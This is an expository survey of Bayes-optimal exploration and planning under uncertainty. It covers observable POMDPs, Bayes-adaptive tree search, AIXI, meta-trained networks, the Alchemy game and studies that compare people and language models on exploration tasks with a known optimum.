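Planning is easier when observations carry enough information about the hidden state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) assumes that for any two beliefs about the hidden state, the distance between the resulting distributions of the next observation is at least a fixed fraction γ of the distance between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. Under this condition, the effect of a wrong initial belief shrinks exponentially, so the agent can plan almost optimally from a short window of recent observations. The planning time is the problem's size raised to a power that grows only with the logarithm of that size. The matching lower bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted.

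The condition does not cover a learner in an unknown environment. The learner sees its position, but two sets of rules can put it in the same position. When they do, that single observation cannot tell them apart, and γ is zero. The learner has to infer the rules from sequences of moves, and an early move is as informative as a recent one, so a short window would discard useful data. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a multi-step version of the condition would also make planning easier.

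*Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) considers an agent that must learn which of a finite list of candidate environments it is in. The *information horizon* is the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know the true environment, whatever policy it has followed. From then on, it needs only the ordinary optimal policy for that environment, which a program can compute in advance for each candidate. The computationally demanding recursion over beliefs then has to cover only the steps before that point. If the task lasts 1,000 steps and the agent always knows the true environment after ten, this cuts the work to about a hundredth.

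The words "whatever policy" make the definition strict. In the corridor example, an agent that paces in the middle never learns anything, so the information horizon is infinite even though the problem is easy. Arumugam and Singh suggest considering a smaller set of policies. They also shorten the horizon by merging beliefs within a distance δ of each other, so that an almost certain agent counts as certain. For ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the resulting loss is 3,600δ. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 therefore requires δ = 1/3,600, which means about 1,800 beliefs for two candidate environments and vastly more for ten.

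### Searching with sampled environments

Since exact planning is out of reach for most environments, researchers look for good decisions from the agent's current position and belief only. Guez and colleagues introduced *Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning* for this purpose in 2012. Before each real action, the agent builds a tree of possible futures by repeating a simulation many times:

1. Draw one complete environment at random from the current belief.
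2. Starting from the current position, move through the tree as if this environment were the true one. At each point, choose the action with the highest sum of two terms: its average return in earlier simulations and a bonus for having been tried rarely.
3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it, and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
4. Add the total reward to the averages of all the actions taken on the way.

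When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It observes the real result, updates its belief once, and starts again.

Like Thompson sampling, this method first samples an environment from the agent's posterior. Thompson sampling then finds the best policy for that environment, as if the agent knew its rules. This method instead chooses actions using only the history within the simulation. Simulations of many different environments pass through the same point in the tree, so the average returns there reflect the agent's uncertainty.

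The method also avoids updating beliefs inside the tree. In the earlier example of an unknown option with a uniform prior, the program can draw θ at random and simulate one pull, which succeeds with probability θ. Simulations with high θ succeed more often, so the average θ among the successful ones is 2/3, the same value Bayes' rule gives. Simulations are sorted by outcome in the same way at every later point. The program also runs faster if it draws only the parts of the environment that a simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster in a maze.

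Guez and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the current belief state converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows, apart from a small error that the user can set. The theorem gives no bound on how many simulations a given problem needs, so it is consistent with PSPACE-hardness. In some artificial problems, this kind of search follows the wrong branch for a very long time. It is also slow when two options have nearly equal values. In a test against the Gittins index with γ = 0.95, the program had to choose between a certain reward of 0.5 per step and an uncertain arm with an index of 0.5044. The two options were worth 10.0836 and 10.088, so the program needed very precise averages to tell them apart.

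The table gives total rewards from the 2012 experiments, which allowed each program between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds of planning per step.

| Method | Loop, 9 positions | Grid, 25 cells | Grid, 100 cells | Maze, 264 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| Tree search with upper and lower bounds | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| Optimistic mix of sampled environments | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
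| Bonus for rarely tried actions | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |

The first method's lead is small in the two easier problems, and in the 25-cell grid its error range overlaps that of the bonus method. In the maze, the agent must make many moves before it sees any reward. A method based on upper bounds gets little guidance until its tree is deep enough to reach the reward, whereas in a method that uses averages, a single lucky simulation raises the averages along its path. Nobody had computed the optimal value for these larger problems, so the scores rank the methods but do not show how far the best one is from Bayes-optimal.

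The method's main advantage is that it can handle richer priors. Guez and colleagues applied it to an infinite grid where each row and each column has its own unknown tendency to contain rewards, so visiting one cell gives information about infinitely many others. Even approximate belief updating is slow in such a model, so an agent that updated at every point of the search tree could hardly plan at all. The agent collected more reward with the correct prior than with one that swapped the tendencies of rows and columns.

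In their 2014 paper, Guez and colleagues tested a planning agent on real data about 8,124 mushrooms, 51.8 per cent of them edible. The agent sees 22 attributes of each mushroom, such as colour and odour, and either eats it or ignores it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom and −15 for eating a poisonous one. Eating at random loses 4.6 per mushroom on average, and the expected immediate reward from eating is positive only if the mushroom is edible with a probability above 0.75. Under the agent's prior, mushrooms fall into an unknown number of groups with similar attributes. Although the data did not come from this model, the agent gained more than it lost without any initial examples. Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse, and Guez and colleagues suspect that it was too optimistic.

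Later methods extended planning to robots, whose positions and actions vary continuously. *Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) assumes a finite list of candidate environments and a value that changes only gradually with position, action and belief. The program stores sample points and estimates the value elsewhere from the nearest ones, with a bonus that grows with the distance. It adds points until they cover the region that a good policy would reach. Unlike the 2012 theorem, the paper's proof bounds the number of steps in which the program is far from optimal, but the bound grows with the number of points needed to cover that region. Other researchers train a neural network on many sampled environments, so that most of the computation happens before the agent acts.

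### A prior over every computable environment

All these methods need someone to choose a prior. Marcus Hutter proposed a general one in 2000 for a theoretical agent called AIXI. It includes every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so a ten-bit program gets about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. AIXI takes the Bayes-optimal action for this prior. No computer can run it, because finding the weights would require knowing which programs ever produce an output. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation that uses a much smaller class of environments and a tree search like the one above, and it learned to play simple games.

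The length of a program depends on the programming language. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other by adding a fixed length to each program, and enough data outweighs the difference. But an agent's data depend on its actions, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language can therefore have permanent effects. For any computable policy, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen positive threshold. The prior puts nearly all its weight on environments where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever.

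In a small example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 receives 0.3 per step from a familiar option, for a discounted total of 3. It believes that trying anything else has a 0.8 probability of bringing no further reward and a 0.2 probability of giving 1 per step forever. Trying something else therefore has an expected value of 2, so the agent stays with the familiar option. Because that option provides no evidence about the alternatives, the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If the alternatives in fact give 1 per step, the agent receives 3 when it could have received 10, but its value gap under its own prior is still zero.

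## Neural networks trained across many related tasks

The tree searches for unknown environments do most of their computing while the agent acts, but an agent can also do it in advance. For a trial with two treatments and 20 patients, a programmer could draw a pair of success rates from the prior, let a neural network with memory treat 20 simulated patients, and adjust the network's weights slightly to increase its successes. The programmer would repeat this millions of times with new rates. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network can adapt to a new pair of rates only through its memory of the results so far. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) treats RL², a method from 2016, as the first landmark among networks of this kind.

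### Why training leads towards the Bayes-optimal policy

The argument rests on three premises: training maximises the right quantity, the network's memory can hold the belief, and training actually finds the maximum.

Training looks for the weights *w* that maximise

$$J(w)=\int p(\theta)\,E\big[\text{total reward}\mid\theta,\pi_w\big]\,d\theta,$$

where π with subscript *w* is the policy that the network follows with those weights. Each simulated trial gives a noisy estimate of this average. This average is also what the Bayes-optimal policy maximises. The network never sees θ, so *J*(*w*) can't exceed the optimal value.

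A network can learn to make the predictions Bayes' rule gives without anyone programming the rule. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next toss of coins whose biases are uniformly distributed. Of the coins that land heads on the first toss, two thirds land heads on the second, so a network that fits these results will predict a 2/3 chance of heads after one head, as Bayes' rule does. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe this as turning a hard inference problem into regression, or curve fitting.

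The memory has to keep whatever the belief depends on. A recurrent network has an internal state *s*, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the latest observation *x*:

$$s_t=g_w(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=f_w(x_t,s_{t-1}),$$

where *y* is its output, for example a probability for each arm. A Bayes-optimal agent in a two-armed bandit has the same form. Its state is the four counts of successes and failures, *g* adds one to a count, and *f* picks the best arm for those counts. A large enough network can imitate both functions.

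Whether training finds the optimum is the least secure premise. In the example with a known option worth 0.55 and two pulls, let *p* be the probability that the network tries the unknown option first, and *q* the probability that it stays with that option after a success. If it always returns to the known option after a failure, its expected total is

$$1.100+p\,(0.0583\,q-0.05).$$

More exploration raises this total only if *q* is above 6/7. A network that hasn't yet learned to stay with a success gets a lower total by exploring, so training lowers *p*. The lower *p* gets, the fewer successes the network encounters and the more slowly *q* improves. The network can end up taking the known option every time, which gives a total of 1.100 instead of the possible 1.108. Training algorithms often add a small bonus for random choices, which helps prevent this but also changes the objective slightly.

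The training objective can also differ from the one the designer wants. The trained policy is at best optimal for the training distribution, and only for average reward. Suppose one box always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them, although many people would not be. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) changed the training process to produce risk-sensitive agents. The learner becomes risk-seeking if another agent in the training environment anticipates its plans and helps them succeed. The paper also gave a learner access to the disagreement within a group of models, which is larger in unfamiliar situations, so that it could learn to act differently when it lacks knowledge.

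### Bandits with a known optimum

The natural first test of the argument uses tasks whose optimal policy is easy to compute. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 such tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation, such as a coin toss or a number from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits. One had uniform priors on both success rates, and another had a prior that favoured one arm, with average success rates of 2/3 and 1/3. The remaining two had normally distributed rewards, with priors of different widths.

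For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured how far the network's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, summed over the 20 steps. Two optimal bandit policies may choose different arms when the arms tie, so for bandits the researchers instead compared total rewards with those of a policy based on the Gittins index. They trained ten networks per task from different starting weights and tested them on 500 episodes. In every task the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the reference, and all ten runs converged to nearly the same behaviour. The networks also played well in episodes of 30 steps, though they had trained only on 20.

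The reference is not exactly optimal for the bandits, because the index assumes endless play and each episode had only 20 pulls. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Mikulik and colleagues used, 36 per cent of the total weight on rewards falls after the twentieth pull. Computing the exact optimum for 20 pulls and two success-or-failure arms takes a recursion over only 8,855 belief states. Their measure also ignores the sign of the difference in reward, so a network that earned slightly more than the reference would look as dissimilar as one that earned slightly less. The match is still good evidence that training found a nearly optimal policy. Training took 100 million steps, so the method is a poor way to solve a problem this small. Its appeal is that the same procedure can run on tasks where no recursion is feasible.

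Good play does not show that the network stores a belief. To test this, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of *simulation* from computer science, in which one machine simulates another if every state of the other machine has a counterpart that leads to the same outputs. They compared the two agents as follows:

1. Give both agents the same sequence of pulls and rewards.
2. Reduce the network's state, 512 numbers in the bandit tasks, to the few directions in which it varies most, as many as the optimal agent's state has numbers. After training, these directions captured 90 to 97 per cent of the variation in the bandit tasks.
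3. Train a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and check the translation on 500 new episodes.
4. Put the translated state into the other agent and compare its output with that of the original.

When translating from the network to the optimal agent, the procedure could recover the counts from the network's state, and the optimal agent behaved almost exactly like the network when given those counts. Translating from the optimal agent to the network often produced different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them as two different states, and no function can map one set of counts to both. The procedure may also contribute, because it sets every untranslated direction to its average value.

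The translation of states is weak evidence on its own. Untrained networks also scored well on it in the bandit tasks, because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, and a second network can compute the counts from that state. The agreement in outputs distinguishes the trained networks from the untrained ones.

Mikulik and colleagues also deliberately violated the premise about memory by training networks that saw only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows made performance much worse. With a window as long as the episode, performance recovered almost completely on some tasks but levelled off below the recurrent network's on others.

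### Alchemy and its ideal observer

Bandits are a favourable case because an agent's beliefs about them reduce to a few counts. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed *Alchemy*, a game with a richer hidden structure but a known prior, so that they could still build a Bayesian reference player. An episode has ten trials. In each trial, the player gets three stones and twelve potions, and can change a stone's size, colour or shape by dipping it in a potion. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points, depending on its appearance, and the player collects the points by dropping it into a cauldron.

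A hidden "chemistry", which stays the same for the whole episode, determines the effects of the potions and the values of the stones. The 167,424 possible chemistries share some rules. The eight possible stones correspond to the corners of a cube, and each potion colour moves a stone along the cube's edges in one direction. Potions come in three pairs of colours with opposite effects, so a player who has seen what red does also knows what green does. Some edges may be missing, in which case a potion has no effect on certain stones. A player who knows these rules needs only a few experiments to identify the chemistry.

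The reference player, which Wang and colleagues call an *ideal observer*, keeps track of all chemistries consistent with its observations. Before each move it searches every sequence of actions and outcomes up to the end of the current trial and picks the action with the highest expected score. It averaged 284.4 points per episode. An oracle that knew the chemistry averaged 288.5, and a random heuristic, which dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, averaged 145.7.

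The ideal observer is not fully Bayes-optimal because it does not plan its learning over the whole episode, so it never uses a potion just to learn something for the next trial. Wang and colleagues note that a full search would be intractable, and argue that it would gain little because one trial usually rules out most chemistries.

The scores support them. The optimal value must lie between the average scores of the ideal observer and the oracle, so planning across trials could add at most about four points, or 1.4 per cent. This bound ignores sampling error, which is about 1.5 points in each average.

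Wang and colleagues trained two agents that were strong at the time, IMPALA and V-MPO, on a version with three-dimensional graphics. IMPALA averaged 140.2 and V-MPO 156.2. V-MPO also played a symbolic version, which removes the need to see and move around, and averaged 155.4 after a billion training episodes. That is 55 per cent of the ideal observer's score, only slightly above the random heuristic's 51 per cent. On a scale where the random heuristic scores 0 and the ideal observer scores 1, V-MPO scores 0.07.

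### Where the training failed

V-MPO's moves revealed the chemistry well enough, but the agent did not use the information. It used more potions than the ideal observer in the first trial and no fewer in the tenth. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the agent various kinds of help in the symbolic game. It scored close to the ideal observer when they added the true chemistry to its input. It also did much better when they supplied the ideal observer's belief, so it could choose good actions once it had that belief.

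The most informative experiment gave the agent no extra information during the test. In training, the agent had to play the game and also predict how many stones and potions of each kind were on the table. These were simple facts about what it could already see, but the extra task brought its score close to the ideal observer's. Since the game and the agent's memory had not changed, the memory must have been large enough. The original training had failed, settling on a policy much like the random heuristic. In the three-dimensional version the agent needed more help, and Wang and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to how it represented what it saw.

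### Learning a model and searching with it

Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers avoided this failure in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training a network only to predict. They recorded a million episodes of random play in symbolic Alchemy and trained a transformer, a network that looks back over its whole recorded history, to predict the next observation and reward. The agent then chose its moves by tree search, using the transformer to simulate the results of possible actions. This is close to the Bayes-adaptive search of Guez and colleagues, except that the network's predictions replace an explicit belief.

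| Player | Score | Scale from random heuristic (0) to ideal observer (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 1.03 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 1 |
| Transformer and search, 10,000 expansions per move | 251.5 | 0.76 |
| Transformer and search, 1,250 expansions | 207.1 | 0.44 |
| Transformer and search, 500 expansions | 161.8 | 0.12 |
| V-MPO | 155.4 | 0.07 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0 |
| Transformer and search, 100 expansions | 79.3 | −0.48 |

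An expansion adds one more simulated action to the tree. The score rises with the amount of search, so the same trained network can play far worse than random dipping or fairly close to the ideal observer, and better predictions alone are not enough. The search simulates only three outcomes of each action, so its estimates are not guaranteed to converge to the true values however long it runs. Pinon and colleagues used a thousandth as many training episodes as V-MPO, but they shifted much of the computing from training to play.

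A network that predicts well can also estimate how informative an observation is. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, used this to train agents whose only aim was to learn about their environment. The simplest measure is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. On average,

$$\text{surprise}=\text{expected information gain}+\text{noise}.$$

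For the first toss of a coin with a uniform prior, the average surprise is 1 bit, made up of 0.279 bits of information about the coin and 0.721 bits of noise. A coin known to be fair also gives 1 bit of surprise, all of it noise. An agent that seeks surprise may therefore keep tossing the fair coin.

Elmoznino and colleagues instead measured how much better the network predicted later observations when it could see the current one than when it could not. For the unknown coin, the average improvement is 0.082 bits with one later toss and 0.126 with two, and it approaches 0.279 as the number of later tosses grows. They tested both measures on Mastermind and on a simplified Alchemy in which the player can combine any stone with any potion at any time. Agents trained to seek surprise did well when results were reliable but worse than random choice when some results were random, while the new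 measure still worked. However, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in environments where each observation also depends on the agent's position, no reward computed from finitely many of the network's predictions always equals the information gain.

They also name a weakness in treating a trained network as a Bayesian predictor. The network learns from sequences that a random player produced, whereas a curious agent acting in environments from the same prior produces unusually informative ones. The network's predictions may therefore be worst where the agent relies on them most.

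### Scores against an oracle

Many studies of trained agents give only the oracle as an upper reference. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model with three billion parameters to play games in blocks of episodes that shared the same environment. After each episode, the block ended with probability 1/*n*, so blocks averaged *n* episodes. The agent received only the game's reward, with no bonus for exploring. In the scores below, 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the average for an oracle.

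| Average block length, *n* | Three-armed bandit | Thompson sampling on the same bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Rentschler and Roberts state that their agent closed 55.2 per cent of the gap between random play and the oracle, but the score for reward per block in their table is 67 per cent. The two figures may average the rewards differently. No learner can score 100 per cent, because the oracle never has to search for the goal. The optimal value for this version of the game is unknown, so neither figure shows how much of the remaining gap a better policy could close.

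In a three-armed bandit with uniform priors, the oracle averages 0.75 per pull and random play averages 0.5. No policy can expect more than 0.5 in a block of one pull, so the optimal score on this scale is 0. It rises to 0.17 for two pulls and 0.28 for three. The scores in the bottom rows of the table are therefore low largely because the blocks are short. The optimum can be computed here, because three arms and 30 pulls give 1.6 million belief states, fewer than in a two-treatment trial with 100 patients.

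Rentschler and Roberts also tested what the network needs to explore. When they cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads its history) to 32, its bandit score dropped to about 0. In Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, cutting the memory to 256 tokens was enough to reduce the score from 0.67 to 0.12. They then trained agents to maximize only the current episode's reward. The score fell to 0.41 in Frozen Lake but hardly changed in the bandit. They explain that the network's choices varied almost randomly with its early history and became more consistent as evidence accumulated, which resembles Thompson sampling. An agent can thus explore without having learned that exploration leads to higher reward later.

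Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) later tested four language models on a text version of Alchemy in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, which was updated in 2025 with newer models. The argument for Bayes-optimality does not cover these models, because they were not trained on tasks drawn from Alchemy's prior. With only the basic instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored significantly above the random heuristic, which V-MPO had barely beaten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not score significantly above it.

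None of the four models improved significantly between the first trial and the last five. When Sawyer and colleagues had the models write a summary after each trial, all but o4-mini improved significantly. In another test, the chemistry changed without warning after ten trials. Gemini and Claude recovered if they wrote summaries and had been told some of the game's rules, but their scores collapsed if they had neither aid.

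Sawyer and colleagues divide every score by that of the oracle, which they label the "Optimal Baseline". In Alchemy this barely affects overall scores, since the ideal observer reaches 98.6 per cent of the oracle's score, but it matters more for measuring improvement within an episode. The ideal observer scores only 4.1 points less than the oracle over ten trials, and the oracle earns about 29 points per trial. Even if the whole gap arose in the first trial, the ideal observer could improve by no more than 0.14 on this scale. Only a player that starts badly can improve much, and a small improvement can mean either that the player learned nothing or that it worked out most of the chemistry within the first trial. Sawyer and colleagues attribute Gemini's small improvement to such early learning, while the other models' low first-trial scores suggest that they learned nothing.

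## People and language models compared with an optimal player

In Alchemy, language models were compared with an oracle and an ideal observer that is only approximately optimal. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a task small enough to solve exactly and gave it to people and language models. With the exact optimum, they could measure how much each player lost by looking in the wrong places and how much by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it saw.

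### One biased button among four

In each round the player presses one of four buttons, A to D, and sees a red or a green light. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the other three show red half the time. After 2 to 15 rounds the player names the button it thinks is biased. A correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. The colours of the lights don't affect the score.

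In each round, each button is available with probability 1/2, and if none is, the program makes one available at random. A player whose favourite button is unavailable has to choose another, which helps show whether it follows the evidence or just presses the same button out of habit.

Start with a probability of 1/4 for each button. A red light is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from an ordinary one, and a green light is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. After *r* reds and *g* greens on a button, its probability is therefore proportional to

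$$1.8^{\,r}\times 0.2^{\,g}.$$

A button needs three reds to make up for one green. The belief state consists of eight counts, two for each button, and the number of rounds left. For 15 rounds there are 490,314 possible sets of counts, so backward recursion takes a few seconds. It differs from the earlier examples only in that the player sees which buttons are available before choosing:

$$V_n(b)=E_A\Big[\max_{a\in A}\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\Big].$$

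*E* with the subscript *A* averages over the possible sets of available buttons, and *V*₀ is the probability of the likeliest button.

The two-round game is short enough to solve by hand. Suppose the player presses A first. It shows red with probability 0.6, in which case the probability that A is biased rises to 0.375. Pressing A again then raises the chance of a correct final answer to 0.442. Pressing another button leaves that chance at 0.375, because even a red would only tie that button with A. If A shows green on the first press, the probability that it is biased drops to 0.0625, and the player should press one of the others, which gives a 0.4375 chance of a correct final answer. With every button available, the optimal player would be right 44.0 per cent of the time. Missing buttons reduce this to 41.7 per cent. A player who chooses the second button at random would be right 39.8 per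 cent of the time.

The optimum rises to 83.4 per cent for 15 rounds and averages 67.8 per cent over all 14 game lengths. A player who guesses without looking gets 25 per cent.

### Why the likeliest button is the one to press

The recursion shows that an optimal player can press the available button most likely to be biased, although exploring usually means trying what one knows least about. An ordinary button behaves like a fair coin, so pressing one that is almost certainly ordinary gives little information. At the start, any press gives an expected 0.104 bits about which button is biased. After a red on A, pressing A again gives an expected 0.133 bits, and pressing any other button gives 0.090.

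The same holds for every belief the player can reach, so a player who maximises expected information gain at each step plays optimally here. That rule failed in the eight-item question game.

Guiomar and colleagues checked the pressing rule against the recursion and found the same value at every game length, up to rounding error. They also varied the number of buttons, their availability and the strength of the bias. In some of these games the rule fell short of the optimum, but never by more than 0.23 percentage points. One such game had three buttons that were always available and a biased button that showed red 70 per cent of the time.

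### Sampling loss and inference loss

A player can miss the optimum by pressing uninformative buttons or by misreading the lights it saw. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues introduced a hybrid player. It keeps the real player's presses and lights, but names the button that is most probable given those lights. The value gap then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{optimum}-\text{hybrid}}_{\text{sampling loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{hybrid}-\text{player}}_{\text{inference loss}}.$$

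The hybrid draws conclusions in the same way as the optimal player, but from the lights the real player saw. Any difference from the optimal player therefore comes from where each looked, and any difference from the real player comes from the final answer.

One 15-round game shows an inference error. Button A had shown three reds and one green, C five reds and two greens, and B and D one of each. The formula gives A a 44 per cent probability of being the biased button, C 29 per cent, and B and D 14 per cent each. At low reasoning effort, the model gpt-oss-20b noted only that C had been red twice and answered C. At high effort, it counted the reds for each button, compared their shares (3/4 for A against 5/7 for C), and correctly answered A. Comparing shares is not the right rule in general. A button with one red from a single press has a higher share than one with nine reds from ten presses,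 but the button with ten presses is 22 times as likely to be the biased one.

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, had proposed a similar split for mazes and grids of rooms with hidden rewards. After each episode, a program finds the best route using only what the agent has seen so far. The *exploration gap* is the best possible return minus the return of that route, and the *exploitation gap* is the return of that route minus what the agent collected. In their small example, an agent that tries a new path would seem to be getting worse if judged by regret alone, which rises from 6 to 12, but its exploration gap falls from 6 to 3.

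But the two splits use different references. Grams and colleagues use the best return of a player who knows the whole map. Their exploration gap therefore includes rewards that no explorer could have found in time, whereas an optimal player has zero sampling loss.

### Forty-six people and 28 models

Guiomar and colleagues recruited 50 people for a one-hour competition, and 46 of them finished all 100 games. They were right in about 61 per cent of games, with individual scores from roughly 37 to 77 per cent. The best scores were above the optimum of 67.8 per cent, which can happen by chance because an optimal player's score over 100 games has a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

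The 28 language models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and several makers of open models. They included GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 mini, GLM-4.5 and versions of Llama and Qwen. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort, and Guiomar and colleagues call the high setting extended reasoning. Most of the others had to answer with a single token. The table gives losses in percentage points, which the researchers measured from an optimum rounded to 68. The last column is calculated from those losses.

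| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort | 7.1 | 18.8 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high effort | 2.8 | about 4.5 | about 61% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 | 60% |
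| Grok 3 mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 | 62% |

At high effort, the best models were right about as often as people. People pressed nearly the right buttons but lost most of their points on the final answer, whereas the models at high effort drew nearly the right conclusions from less informative observations. Across the eight models, extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by only 3.0.

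Every model had a higher sampling loss than people did. The difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

The raw difference between 10.9 and 3.0 exaggerates the contrast, because players have less to lose in sampling. When Guiomar and colleagues altered a simulated optimal player so that its presses followed the evidence only weakly, it lost 7 points, compared with 39 when they did the same to its final answers. At low effort, the eight models' average sampling loss was 8.0 points, about what one would expect from players who ignore the evidence when choosing a button. Extended reasoning removed a little over a third of that loss and almost four fifths of the inference loss, so the contrast is smaller in relative terms but still present.

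Sampling loss is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.9 points for 2,800 games. Qwen 7B, answering with a single token, had a sampling loss of 5.4, lower than GPT-5's 6.4 at high effort. This difference doesn't show that Qwen 7B explores better.

Some models pressed unavailable buttons or gave malformed answers, which wasted rounds. Human players could not do this because their screens accepted only valid presses. In games without such errors, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by 3.9, so the errors explain only a small part of the difference.

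Too little reasoning about each press does not explain it either. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each press and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. Guiomar and colleagues also scored each press by dividing the probability of the chosen button by that of the most likely available button, so an optimal press scores 1. Extended reasoning raised the average from 0.67 to 0.75. People came closer to 1, and their lead was largest when the most likely button was unavailable.

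Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on human choices from psychology experiments, performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models.

### Looking in the right place in 2026

The models in the button study date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may have narrowed the gap. The evidence on newer models comes from other tasks and suggests that they have similar trouble deciding where to look.

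Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five language models, including GPT-5.4, choose batches of experiments from seven real datasets on topics such as proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. They compared the models with statistical programs that explicitly estimate the uncertainty about each untested candidate. No setup decisively beat the average statistical program across datasets. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning records, yet mostly picked candidates close to those they had already tested. Giving them a tool that reported uncertainty only partly corrected this. Akke and colleagues describe their Bayesian reference as a diagnostic rather than an optimum, so the study shows how the models' choices differed from the programs' but does not measure how far either was from the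 best possible choices.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tried to correct the problem through training in three models that work from images. In one task, an agent lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden object and can answer at any time. The simulator has the rules of the task, so it can compute the exact probability of each answer after every lift. During training, it rewarded the agent for continuing while several answers were possible and for answering once the evidence was sufficient. It also scored the agent's choice of what to look at next.

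The untrained models often wrote that several answers were still possible and then answered anyway. On three benchmarks, the share of episodes in which they had sufficient evidence when they answered was 8, 0.4 and 36 per cent, compared with 51, 12 and 74 per cent for the trained models. Training taught the models to look for longer but did little to improve where they looked, since each step added about as much evidence as a step by an untrained model. The button task could not have shown that training lengthens the search, because its number of rounds is fixed.

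### Battleship and the best single question

For larger games, researchers often score each question against the best possible single question, which is much easier to compute than an optimal policy. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Battleship in which a Captain has up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions to sink ships hidden on a board of 64 squares. The Captain's partner, the Spotter, can see the whole board and answers the questions.

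Spotters make mistakes, and Grand and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is wrong. If the true answer is "yes" with probability *p*, the expected information gain of a question is

$$H(0.1+0.8\,p)-H(0.1),$$

where *H*(*x*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *x*. The gain is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. No yes-or-no question can bring more under this assumption. A question that gets a "yes" a quarter of the time brings 0.412 bits, which is also about the median for the 42 people who played the game. Their mean was lower, at 0.351 bits.

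Grand and colleagues improved language models' questions by having each model propose up to ten candidates. They translated these into short programs and ran them on a large sample of boards that fitted everything known so far. The Captain then asked the question with the highest expected information gain. This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, which is 43 per cent of the ceiling. The best average was 0.500 bits, or 94.2 per cent of the ceiling.

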